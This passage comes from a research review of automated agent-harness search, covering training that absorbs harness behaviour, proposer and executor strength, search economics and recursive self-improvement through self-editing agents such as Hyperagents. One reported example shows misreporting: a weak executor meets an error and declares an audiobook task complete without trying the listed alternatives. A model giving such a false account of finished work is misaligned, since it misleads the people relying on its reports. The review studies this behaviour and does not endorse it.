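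So the 9B model may have improved because it learned the behaviour the search discovered, or because it trained on its own best plans. Training a model on good runs from the starting harness would separate these explanations, but Tian and colleagues did not do this. They did train an adapter on the same inputs with shuffled outputs, and its held-out score was 22.7 points below the untrained model's. That rules out a benefit from the training procedure alone, but it doesn't show that the good runs had to come from the searched design.

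#### A gain that stayed in the harness

The same method failed on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. The search raised the 9B model's score from 25.6 to 34.4 on 117 new tasks, mostly by showing the model the last two web pages instead of one. Tian and colleagues then trained the model on 157 successful runs, both with adapters and by updating all its weights. In the starting harness, the trained models scored 21.6 and 23.1, no better than the original model's 25.6.

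The likely reason is that a model can't use a page that is no longer in its input. Tian and colleagues conclude that training can absorb changes to a model's output, but not changes to its input. They drew this rule from two benchmarks after seeing the results, so it needs further tests, but it agrees with the earlier evidence about tools and task-specific facts.

### Imitation and on-policy correction

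A team could also train its model on a stronger model's runs, which Yu and colleagues call expert imitation. This training made Qwen3-Coder-30B 14.9 points worse in its searched design, but raised its average success rate in the plain harness from 29.2% to 35.5%.

Their explanation is that Qwen learned Gemini's knowledge along with a way of planning that it could not carry out. In the plain harness, the extra knowledge helped more than the new way of planning hurt. The searched design already supplied much of that knowledge and relied on Qwen's own step-by-step approach, so training helped less and did more harm.

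In a repeat with Gemma 4, one task was to count approved product reviews on a shop's administration site. The original model followed the harness's instructions, filtered the list by status and correctly answered 346. After training on Gemini's runs, it skipped the filter and reported 351, the total for all reviews. It had picked up Gemini's habit of answering quickly but not the skill needed to do so reliably.

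On-policy correction, which uses training examples from situations the model reached through its own choices, changes much less of the model's behaviour. Qwen first attempts the task in the searched design. If it fails, an automated agent finds the turn where the run went wrong, and a stronger model rewrites only that turn. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen on about 500 examples, mostly these corrections.

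The corrected model scored 79.7%, 16.6 points above the imitation-trained one. Its 1.7-point lead over the untrained model could be chance, since the standard errors were 1.0 and 0.7 points. The experiment therefore shows that training doesn't always reduce performance with a searched design, but gives only weak evidence that training improves it. Yu and colleagues tested the corrected model only with the design attached, so they did not show that it no longer needs the design.

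#### Removing the design after correction

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a similar kind of correction in *Harness-Zero* and did remove the design. Their starting harness had only a Bash tool. A search produced a specialised harness for each of three areas: spreadsheets, AppWorld (tasks that span several applications) and chemistry. They rewrote each harness as private guidance for GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked every action that Qwen3.5-9B proposed. If Qwen tried to finish too early, for example, Sol could replace that action with code that checked the work. Every replacement had to run in the Bash-only harness, so Qwen never trained on tools it would later lack.

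The untrained model averaged 23.3% in the plain harness and 41.7% in the searched designs. After training, it averaged 44.3% in the plain harness. This is a large gain of 21 points over the untrained model in the same harness, but the 2.6-point lead over the searched designs means little because the results come from single runs on 56 to 100 test items per area. The trained model also read 27 to 87% fewer tokens per task than the untrained model did in the searched designs.

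In chemistry, the model had to predict which substances would react to form a given molecule. The trained model scored 30%, while the untrained model with the design scored 38%. That design also supplied facts about reactions and a tool for checking chemical formulas. In the other two areas, where the designs mostly taught procedures, the trained model beat the untrained model with its design.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed a similar split. With the designs evolved for Qwen, it gained 16 points in chemistry and 1 on spreadsheets, and lost 1.8 on AppWorld. Sol mostly didn't need the procedures that a small model could learn from training. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro still gained 16.1 points on AppWorld, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily have those procedures already.

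#### Where the training runs come from

Ye and colleagues also compared several sources of training data on the chemistry task. Each source supplied 500 runs, including failed ones. The untrained model scored 12%.

| Source of the runs | Successful runs | Score after training, plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the plain harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the searched design | 62.0% | 3% |
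| Qwen in the searched design | 39.4% | 12% |
| Qwen, with Sol's corrections but no searched guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Qwen, with Sol's corrections based on the correct answer | 98.6% | 15% |
| Qwen, with Sol's corrections based on searched guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

The three correction rows used the same reviewer, so the 19-point difference between guided and unguided correction is good evidence that the search had found behaviour worth teaching. Sol's runs in the searched design were the worst training data because the trained model kept calling tools that were no longer available.

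Training Qwen on its own runs in the design didn't help in the chemistry comparison, although a similar method worked in the travel-planning experiment. Tian and colleagues trained only on high-scoring runs, while the chemistry comparison also kept failures. The chemistry design also depended more on special tools. Either difference could explain the result.

A run can also leave out the decisions that made it succeed. If a harness rejects a draft answer and the model then looks for more evidence, training on that run teaches the model to continue after a rejection, but not to notice a weak draft on its own. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) therefore wrote such decisions into the training text as outputs that the model must produce, then trained the model on runs from progressively weaker versions of a hand-designed harness.

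Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.9 on questions about software repositories with tools alone and 66.8 with the full harness, which also tracks progress, sets a workflow and checks answers. Ordinary training on full-harness runs lowered the tools-only score to 16.5. When the training included the decisions, the tools-only score rose to 72.0, and two further stages raised it to 77.0. By then, the model scored 76.5 with the full harness, so the full harness no longer helped.

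The score of 16.5 probably reflects other problems too. Ordinary training on tools-only runs also scored badly, at 32.5, and the two methods gave the model different amounts of training. The larger Qwen3.5-35B had little to learn from the harness on this benchmark, since before any training it already scored higher with tools alone (78.1) than with the full harness (76.2).

Putting a harness back after training can make a model's answers worse. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model that learned to compare possible criminal charges. The restored harness gave the model similar past cases, many of which pointed to an obvious but wrong charge, and the model followed them instead of making its own comparison.

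### What Anthropic removed after new releases

Developers report similar changes between model releases. An Anthropic engineer removed two components from a harness that builds complete applications, according to the company's post on harness design for long-running applications.

The first was the context reset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it predicted that it would soon run out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Shortening the conversation did not solve this, so the harness cleared the whole conversation and started a new agent with written notes on the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes them as "dead weight" on the newer model.

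The other component divided the work into sprints. The model built one feature at a time, after agreeing with a separate evaluator on what would count as finished. The engineer removed the sprints when using Claude Opus 4.6, which planned more carefully and could work for longer. The model then worked on a music program for over two hours without losing track of the task.

The engineer kept the planner and the evaluator. The planner expands a short request into a full specification, and without it the model built simpler applications. The evaluator now checked the work at the end instead of after each sprint. It found, for example, that the music program's record button did not record anything. On tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense. The engineer also added instructions on how to build AI agents into the applications, because Claude's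 training data contained little on the subject.

These are one engineer's judgements of a few applications, without scores for each component before and after the change. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained the newer models on runs from these harnesses. The account is good evidence that components become redundant between releases, but not that this kind of training causes the redundancy.

Anthropic concludes that the range of useful harnesses "moves" rather than shrinks as models improve. It expects some parts of the surrounding system to last, including a permanent session log and a place to run code.

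### Does absorption end the value of search?

These results could mean that training makes design search unnecessary. On the travel-planning tasks, search and training each brought the 9B model to about 45 points, and using both did not raise the score further. If ordinary training on successful runs can reach that score, a developer could skip the search. A team that uses a closed model could wait for the next release, although the model's developer may not train it on that team's kind of task.

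The other reading is that search produces behaviour to train on. Each design is then only needed temporarily, and it is a sign of success when the trained model no longer needs it. The chemistry comparison supports this reading, because Qwen learned far more from the same reviewer with the searched guidance than without it. On spreadsheets and AppWorld, Ye and colleagues also found that their method beat training on Qwen's own successful runs, even when Qwen had twice as many attempts.

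*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that a good harness was most useful during training. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, adding the harness only after training recovered little of the benefit. But the gains may depend on keeping the harness used in training. Ye and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which training with several harnesses did not improve results in a new, minimal one.

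The evidence favours search as a source of training material for small models on specialised tasks. To test whether it deserves its cost, researchers would train two copies of a model with the same total budget. One copy would learn from runs that used a searched design, and the other from runs in the starting harness, with the money saved on search spent on more runs or more training. The value of the search as a source of training material is then

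V = S(h0, M_search) − S(h0, M_plain)

If V is zero, training can achieve the same result without search. A positive V shows that the search was worthwhile once. To find out whether searching is still worthwhile, researchers would have to search again with the trained model, train on the new runs and measure V again.

Some methods repeat the cycle of search and training. *WHALE* alternates between updating the weights and searching for a new harness. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) does the same for an agent that uses a diffusion model, the type best known for generating images, resetting the harness after training and then evolving it again. Tian and colleagues stopped after one cycle, so they did not test whether a new search would help the trained 9B model.

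The cycle could end when a search finds almost nothing new, because the model then has little to learn from the resulting runs. Their result with another model, Gemma 4 12B, shows how this could happen. The search raised the model's held-out score by only 1.2 points, and training on the runs added at most 1.8, both within the noise.

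## Do better models make better searchers?

In a design search, a stronger model may write better harnesses as the proposer, which would make searching again more worthwhile, but it may also need less help as the executor, which would make searching again less worthwhile. A team that upgrades both roles at once can't tell from the new uplift which upgrade caused the change.

### Proposing and benefiting

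Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested the proposer, which edits the harness, separately from the executor, which uses it to do tasks. They tried seven proposers with the same three executors, then six executors with the same three proposers. In each pairing, the executor worked through tasks in batches, and after each batch the proposer read the records and edited the harness for the next. A task's score was fixed before the proposer saw the result, so no edit could raise the score of the task that prompted it.

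The proposers could write skills, which are short procedures that the executor loads when it needs them. On MCP-Atlas, a test with 220 real software tools, they could also edit the prompt and memory. They could never change tools or control code.

If Δ(f, e) is the gain of executor f with proposer e, the two measures are

proposing score of e = average of Δ(f, e) over the three executors

benefit score of f = largest Δ(f, e) over the three proposers

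The table gives both in percentage points. SkillsBench is a set of 86 varied tasks.

| Model | Proposing: SWE-bench | Proposing: MCP-Atlas | Proposing: SkillsBench | Benefit: SWE-bench | Benefit: MCP-Atlas | Benefit: SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
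| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability hardly affects how well it proposes. The best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points, and a different model led on each benchmark. On one SkillsBench task, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same five steps, and either skill raised Opus's score from 0.67 to 1.

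A three-point gap is small compared with the differences between executors, but large compared with some of the gains. On MCP-Atlas, the only benchmark where proposers could change more than skills, Opus 4.6's edits added six times as much as Qwen3-235B's.

Mid-strength executors gained most on SWE-bench and MCP-Atlas. The weakest, Qwen3-32B, often failed to use the harness at all. It loaded a skill in 25% of its SkillsBench runs, compared with 96% for Opus, and followed the loaded skill in only 14% of those runs, compared with 76% for Opus. In one run, a skill for making an audiobook listed alternatives in case the first speech tool failed. The first step produced an error, and Qwen declared the task complete without trying any of the alternatives.

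Lin, Wu and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a lack of headroom. That explains only part of the difference, because on SWE-bench the searches removed 24% of Qwen3-235B's errors but 10% of Opus's. Among the three Claude models, the share of errors removed fell with strength only on SkillsBench, from 16% for Haiku to 8% for Opus. It went from 7% for Haiku to 10% for Opus on SWE-bench, and from 6% to 9% on MCP-Atlas.

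### Proposers that can rewrite the code

Proposers differ much more when they can edit the whole harness. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models as proposers on the same search problems: document questions (OfficeQA), research in a fixed collection (BrowseComp-Plus), command-line work (Terminal-Bench) and general assistance (GAIA). Each problem has one fixed executor and a deliberately simple starting harness. The GAIA harness doesn't work at all, so the proposer has to build an agent from scratch.

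The proposer gets full results on a fifth of the tasks and only an average score on another two-fifths. It can run the executor over each of these sets up to four times, with no limit on its own reasoning. It then submits one harness, which the benchmark tests three times on the remaining tasks. The score is the share of headroom the harness gains, which is the same measure as the share of errors removed. The table shows averages over two searches, and every proposer works in the same coding agent, OpenCode.

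| Proposer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 48% | 29% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 16% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 9% | 13% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14% | 2% | 4% | 17% |

Opus 5 came first and Terra last on all four problems. The other three models were often too close to rank, and their order depended on the software they ran in. For example, Sol's OfficeQA score rose from 29% to 49% when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex.

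The most direct evidence that better models search better comes from comparing successive releases. Ursekar and colleagues ran five GPT models and five Claude Opus models as proposers on OfficeQA, keeping the executor, budget and starting harness fixed. The GPT models' gains rose with every release, from 3% of the headroom to 49%. The Opus models' gains ranged from 37% to 59% and rose overall, though not with every release. The comparison covers only one problem, but it isolates the proposer's contribution.

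Ready-made harnesses are a harder comparison. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, with the same executor for each problem. The middle column shows Opus 5's gains converted back into scores.

| Problem | Starting harness | Opus 5's searched design | Best ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1 | 75.6 | 73.4 (mini-swe-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.2 | 72.0 | 70.1 (mini-swe-agent) |
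| Terminal-Bench | 24.1 | 46.1 | 60.7 (OpenCode) |
| GAIA | 0.0 | 47 | 50.8 (OpenHands) |

The best proposer gained 41.5 points on OfficeQA, only about two more than a team would have gained by installing mini-swe-agent. On Terminal-Bench, it finished almost 15 points behind a free alternative. The rise across GPT releases may therefore show that models are getting better at rebuilding harnesses human engineers have already built. A search that started from the best ready-made harness might have done better, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

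Ursekar and colleagues also found that proposers that experimented with more parts of the harness tended to gain more, while those that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less. The second finding contrasts with the Meta-Harness experiment, where access to full traces helped a great deal. But both findings are correlations, and only 7 of the 111 searches requested detailed traces.

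#### One harness for three kinds of work

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each of nine proposers to build a single harness for web research, office work and general agent tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the executor, and its starting harness had only a shell and a way to submit an answer. Proposers could use up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. They saw results on 160 tasks, and the final score came from 448 others.

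The starting harness scored 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 46.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 45.8 and GLM-5.2 with 43.5. Gemma-4-31B did worst with 35.9. A combination of human-designed harnesses, one for each kind of work, scored 47.5.

About four-fifths of Sol's gain came from web research, where it wrote tools to search the web and clean up pages. No proposer gained more than 3.3 points on office work. Sol handled the different kinds of work mostly by routing each to its own prompts and tools, and its harness had no effective way to check answers or shorten long conversations.

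Huang and colleagues chose tasks in a way that makes harness design look more important than it would on an ordinary sample. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses from earlier searches and favoured tasks on which the better harnesses did better than the weaker ones. The proposers in those earlier searches were Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first three then took the top three places on the leaderboard, and may have been helped by the selection of tasks on which harnesses like theirs raise scores.

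Even so, a 10-point range between the best and worst proposers is hard to reconcile with Lin, Wu and colleagues' finding that proposers were nearly equal. A likely reason is that the studies allowed different kinds of edits. A small model may summarise a procedure from a log about as well as a large one, but building a working search tool and judging it from noisy scores takes more skill. This explanation is untested, because none of these studies gave the same proposers both narrow and wide editing rights.

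#### Larger budgets and other executors

Huang and colleagues also ran two proposers, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, with half and three-quarters of the full budget. Both did better with each increase. But each result comes from one search. Qwen's full-budget search also stopped after 15 rounds, the limit at three-quarters of the budget, so its last improvement may be largely luck. On HarnessOpt-Bench, over half of the searches used up at least one of their allowances for running the executor, so a larger budget might have helped there too.

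The same two proposers also worked with two other executors. The paper describes new searches for each executor, so although it calls the resulting harnesses "highly transferable", the results are evidence about repeating the search rather than reusing a harness unchanged with a different executor.

| Executor | Starting harness | Proposer Qwen3.7-Max | Proposer GLM-5.2 | Headroom gained with GLM-5.2 |
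|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 17% |

A stronger executor needs a more careful proposer. With GLM-5.2 as proposer, the search gained fewer points for the strongest executor than for weaker ones, but nearly the same share of the headroom. With Qwen3.7-Max as proposer, that share fell from 16% for the weakest executor to 8% for the strongest, partly because Qwen's harness lowered the GLM-5.2 executor's score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

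### Searching again across four generations

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared fresh and continued searches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 across four generations of Gemini models. Each fresh search started from the plain harness. From the second generation onward, each continued search started with the previous model's design and a record of how that design had developed. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved.

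| Executor | Plain harness | Fresh search | Continued search | Errors removed by fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.5 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 57% |

Fresh search helped all four models, and it removed a larger share of errors with each generation. This is the best direct evidence so far that searching again can keep helping as models improve. It is limited because each score comes from one search and there are only 45 held-out tasks, so Argon's gain of 5.9 points amounts to between two and three tasks. The table also has no comparison with extra sampling at the same compute.

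Continued search beat fresh search by 3.5 and 1.6 points with two of the three later models, and lost by 0.8 points with the third, Argon. The first row does not test inheritance, because both searches began from the same plain harness.

A better proposer made less difference on this benchmark, where strong models have little room to improve. Yu, Xia and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Claude Opus 5.5 as the proposer and kept Gemini as the executor. When the search started from Terminus-2, Opus's design scored 3.1 points higher than Gemini's on the search tasks but only 0.05 points higher on held-out tasks. When it started from another harness, Opus's design scored 1.1 points higher on held-out tasks.

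### Starting from an earlier design

Starting from an old design can also set a new search back. Yu, Xia and colleagues took designs found with Opus 5.5 as executor and continued the search on the same benchmarks with Gemini 3.8 Flash as executor. Every search had ten rounds, with five harnesses proposed per round. The scores below are on held-out tasks.

| Work | Plain harness | Old design before new search | Fresh search | Search from old design | Search from old design and record |
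|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16.4 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Text classification | 78.3 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Office and professional work | 73.9 | 68.4 | 83.0 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Engineering design | 39.1 | 34.8 | 40.9 | 42.6 | 50.4 |

In all four areas, the old design scored below the plain harness when reused unchanged. In three of them, a search that started from the old design also finished below one that started from scratch. The search that gave the proposer the record of the earlier search finished highest in all four areas.

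The record groups past edits by the problem they were meant to solve. For each edit, it stores the reason, the tasks the proposer expected it to fix, and the result of the program's test. A list of problems without this history helped less.

In one coding search, the old design had a gate, which is code that stops the agent from finishing until its commands have run successfully. With the record, the proposer kept the gate and added a check for new tasks where a valid solution isn't necessarily a good one. Without the record, the proposer edited the gate four times, twice to fix cases where the agent could not finish at all. It also mistook the inherited gate for its own work from the first round.

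These single comparisons could partly reflect luck, so Yu, Xia and colleagues repeated the coding experiment ten times, changing the benchmark instead of the model. The designs averaged 18.4% at the start, and further search raised the average to 19.3% without the record and 21.7% with it. Search with the record scored higher in nine of the ten pairs, and its average advantage was 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.7).

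The record comes from an earlier search of ten rounds. A team that has already run that search loses little by saving its history. A team starting now would need to know how two searches in sequence compare with one search of twice the length, which this experiment did not test.

### When does a new search pay for itself?

Suppose a search costs C dollars, including the tests of its result. The team runs n tasks a week and uses the design for W weeks. The design raises the share of tasks solved by u, each extra solved task is worth v dollars, and the design adds d dollars to the cost of running each task. The net benefit is

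nW(uv − d) − C

The design pays for itself after C / (uv − d) tasks if uv is greater than d. For a team that already has a harness, u is the gain over the best alternative available to it, such as its old design or a ready-made agent.

Reported search costs vary widely. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), each search cost $4.03 to $12.35, and the cheapest used the paper's own method, which needs no task evaluations. Hu and colleagues spent $300 to $500. On Evo-Bench, the proposer's model calls cost less than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and more than $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Evo-Bench figures exclude the cost of the executor, which a full search would run about 4,500 times.

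One guide to W is how often the leading model changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model held first place on its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. This is a pessimistic estimate for most teams, because they don't switch every time another developer takes the lead, and an old design may still help after a switch. Google's documentation for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash dates from May and September 2026, so a team that stayed with that line would have had about 17 weeks. The search takes little of this time. Yu, Xia and colleagues needed about four hours per coding round, or less than two days for ten rounds.

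This example is invented, except for the seven-week lifetime and the search cost, which is at the high end of the reported range. The team runs 500 tasks a week, a solved task is worth $2, the uplift is 3 points, and the design adds one cent to the cost of each task. The other rows change one input at a time.

| Case | Tasks before replacement | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Search costs $500, all other inputs as above | 3,500 | −$325 |
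| Search costs $10 | 3,500 | +$165 |
| Design lasts 17 weeks | 8,500 | −$75 |
| 5,000 tasks a week | 35,000 | +$1,250 |
| A solved task is worth $20 | 3,500 | +$1,565 |
| Uplift is 10 points | 3,500 | +$165 |
| Uplift is zero | 3,500 | −$535 |

In this example, the pace of model releases matters less than the number of tasks. Extending the design's life from 7 to 17 weeks still leaves the search unprofitable, while running ten times as many tasks makes it clearly profitable. For a team with few tasks of low value, the search cost determines whether the search is worthwhile.

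For a team with a lot of work, whether the search pays for itself depends mainly on the uplift. At 5,000 tasks a week, the design needs an uplift of only 1.2 points to break even within seven weeks. But if the true uplift is zero or negative, more tasks only increase the loss. The uplift also depends on what the design is compared with. With the $500 search cost and the same value per task, Opus 5's 41.5-point gain on OfficeQA would pay for the search after about 610 tasks, but its lead of roughly 2.2 points over mini-swe-agent would take about 14,700 tasks, or 29 weeks at 500 a week.

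Small improvements are also expensive to confirm. If a model solves about 70% of tasks, measuring the difference between two harnesses to within three percentage points takes around 1,800 tasks per harness, assuming separate samples. Yang and colleagues report a cost of roughly three cents per Terminal-Bench task for DeepSeek. At that rate, the test would cost about $100, or 25 times as much as their cheapest search.

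## Can design search drive AI-led AI improvement?

A team can also use design search to improve an agent that does AI research. If a better harness makes that agent a better researcher, the agent may then design a still better harness or help train a better model, and either could improve the next round. People usually call this recursive self-improvement, although they disagree about what counts. A METR research note (2026) lists uses of the term that range from any feedback of AI on its own development to growth that needs no people.

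Hu and colleagues automated one part of this loop. In Meta Agent Search, the proposer writes new harnesses for the executor, but the proposer's own instructions never change. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a coding agent edit its own code. The program keeps successful versions in an archive, picks one, has it write a changed copy of itself, and tests the copy on programming tasks. Editing an agent is also programming, so a version that does better on the tasks may also be better at making the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised the agent's score on a coding benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7% without changing the base model.

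*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, a survey by Weng (2026), makes the wider case for this route. Weng, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, expects harness work to move towards self-improvement and automated research, but finds it hard to forecast how much future progress will depend on harnesses. Models may also absorb many of the improvements. Even then, "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear" (Weng, quoted in NeuronFeed).

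### How shrinking gains add up

Whether the loop keeps going depends on how each round's gain compares with the last. As an illustration, suppose the first round adds g points and every later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the gains add up to

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

With a first gain of 10 points, the results are:

| r | First four gains | Total after many rounds |
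|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | no limit, and each gain is larger |

A system with an r of 0.5, where each gain is half the previous one, does improve itself, but it gets half of its total gain in the first round. Evidence that an agent has improved its own harness once, or even five times, therefore doesn't show that the process will continue. The important measurement is the size of each gain relative to the previous one.

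A search that keeps rearranging the same prompts and tools will probably have a low r, because it finds the easiest improvements first. New tools could raise r by letting the agent make or check changes that it could not before. Harder tasks help when the benchmark sets the limit. New weights can raise the limit that the base model imposes.

The loop also needs part of each gain to improve the proposer's own work, or r won't stay high. A harness that makes an agent better at booking travel won't help it design harnesses.

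### A proposer that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding being useful both for doing the tasks and for proposing changes to the agent, and part of its proposer stays fixed. This part is a procedure, written by people, that turns test results into instructions for what the agent should change. Zhang and colleagues made this procedure editable. Their hyperagent is a single program containing the agent that does the tasks and the proposer, which they call the meta agent. The proposer can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The base model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to modify next all stay fixed.

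They tested this on two tasks besides coding. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Search with a fixed proposer, as in Meta Agent Search | 0.0 | 0.213 |
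| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the search with a fixed proposer, but their lead over the hand-adapted version could be due to chance. The paper-review gain looks larger than it is because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Guesses in the correct format would score about 0.5 if the test has equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

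A second experiment tested whether the proposer itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues gave proposers that had developed on these two tasks a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from editing themselves further. Starting from the original task agent, the transferred proposers raised the median score by 0.620 after 50 rounds, while the original proposer raised it by 0.0. Transferring the old task agent without its proposer added only 0.100.

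This is good evidence that a system can learn a better way of improving agents and use it on a different kind of task. The transferred proposers had written code to track scores across rounds, and they kept notes on what had worked and why. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that a new search did better when it was given the record of an old one.

The evidence for compounding is much weaker. In a longer test of 200 rounds, Zhang and colleagues let the proposers keep editing themselves. Runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred systems had a large lead after 50 rounds and had lost nearly all of it by round 200. A better proposer seems to have reached about the same level sooner. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established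 self-accelerating improvement.

When the search started from a strong human-written grader, it raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This is a more realistic guide to what a developer with a good harness might gain.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by the success of its descendants, because the agent with the best task score may not be the best at producing improvements. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outer loop that improves the whole search procedure, including its evaluator, over many kinds of task, but reports no experiments.

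### Does a frozen model impose a ceiling?

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) explains why a loop might level off and how it might avoid doing so. Suppose an agent keeps revising its work and no version it can reach has a quality above B. If the first version has quality V₀, later gains can total at most B − V₀, so they must shrink towards zero as the rounds continue.

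But B depends on which changes the agent can make, and rewriting the harness may let it make more. In their example, an agent has a test that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code. The agent writes a small script that isolates the fault, and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check patches that it previously could not verify, although its weights have not changed.

The argument assumes that harness changes can bring new solutions within reach of a frozen model, and that each model has some final limit that no harness it can build will exceed. If both assumptions hold, a self-improving harness could make sudden advances for a while, but the system would eventually need new weights to go further. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have tested neither assumption.

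Their experiments cover only the simpler case of an agent revising its work in a fixed harness. Two Claude models had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. With Claude Sonnet, the average score rose by 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 in the three rounds after the first attempt. Each gain was about 0.43 times the one before, similar to the illustration with a low r. At that rate, all further rounds would add only about 0.02 in total. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033, which don't follow a constant ratio.

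The experiment's design could have caused part of this decline, because the agent stopped working on an issue once it passed the tests, which left fewer and harder issues for each later round. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company and found that the amount of code changed usually fell over a session. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. Since people also make large changes first and polish afterwards, the decline doesn't show that the AI had reached its limit.

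Another reason shrinking gains are weak evidence of a ceiling is that gains can shrink towards zero and still add up without limit. This happens, for example, if each round's gain is 10 points divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on). Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues overlook this when they say that a growing harness with shrinking gains must still level off. Scores must level off on a test marked out of 100, but they need not on a measure without a maximum, such as the number of different problems solved.

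They propose an experiment to test their main idea. Researchers would give the same model four harnesses in turn: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one in which the agent can write new tools and keep them. The agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds with each harness, and the researchers would count how many tasks it solves at least once in many attempts. If it solves no additional tasks with the later harnesses, they only help it reach the same solutions sooner.

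Nobody has reported running this experiment, but results on the ARC-AGI-3 games give some support to the first assumption. With the same weights and the same limit on game actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18 points higher when it could also write tools and other code than when it could rewrite only its memory. But without many repeated attempts, we can't tell whether writing code let the agent solve games it couldn't have solved otherwise or only made it more reliable on games it could already solve.

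### One completed cycle

*SoL-Pi* shows how much work one cycle of a broad harness search can take. The search began with 152 proposed directions for saving tokens and ended with four changes after more than 3,000 runs. One of them, which lets an agent edit a file and run a test in a single step, took 27 iterations. The executor did not reliably follow prompt instructions to use the combined step, so the research agent changed the tool's definition. It also began to track how often the executor used the step, a metric the researchers had not specified.

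The gains from successful changes don't necessarily add up. The table shows average scores on EdgeBench when *SoL-Pi* added each change alone to the starting harness, Pi, and when it added all four together.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
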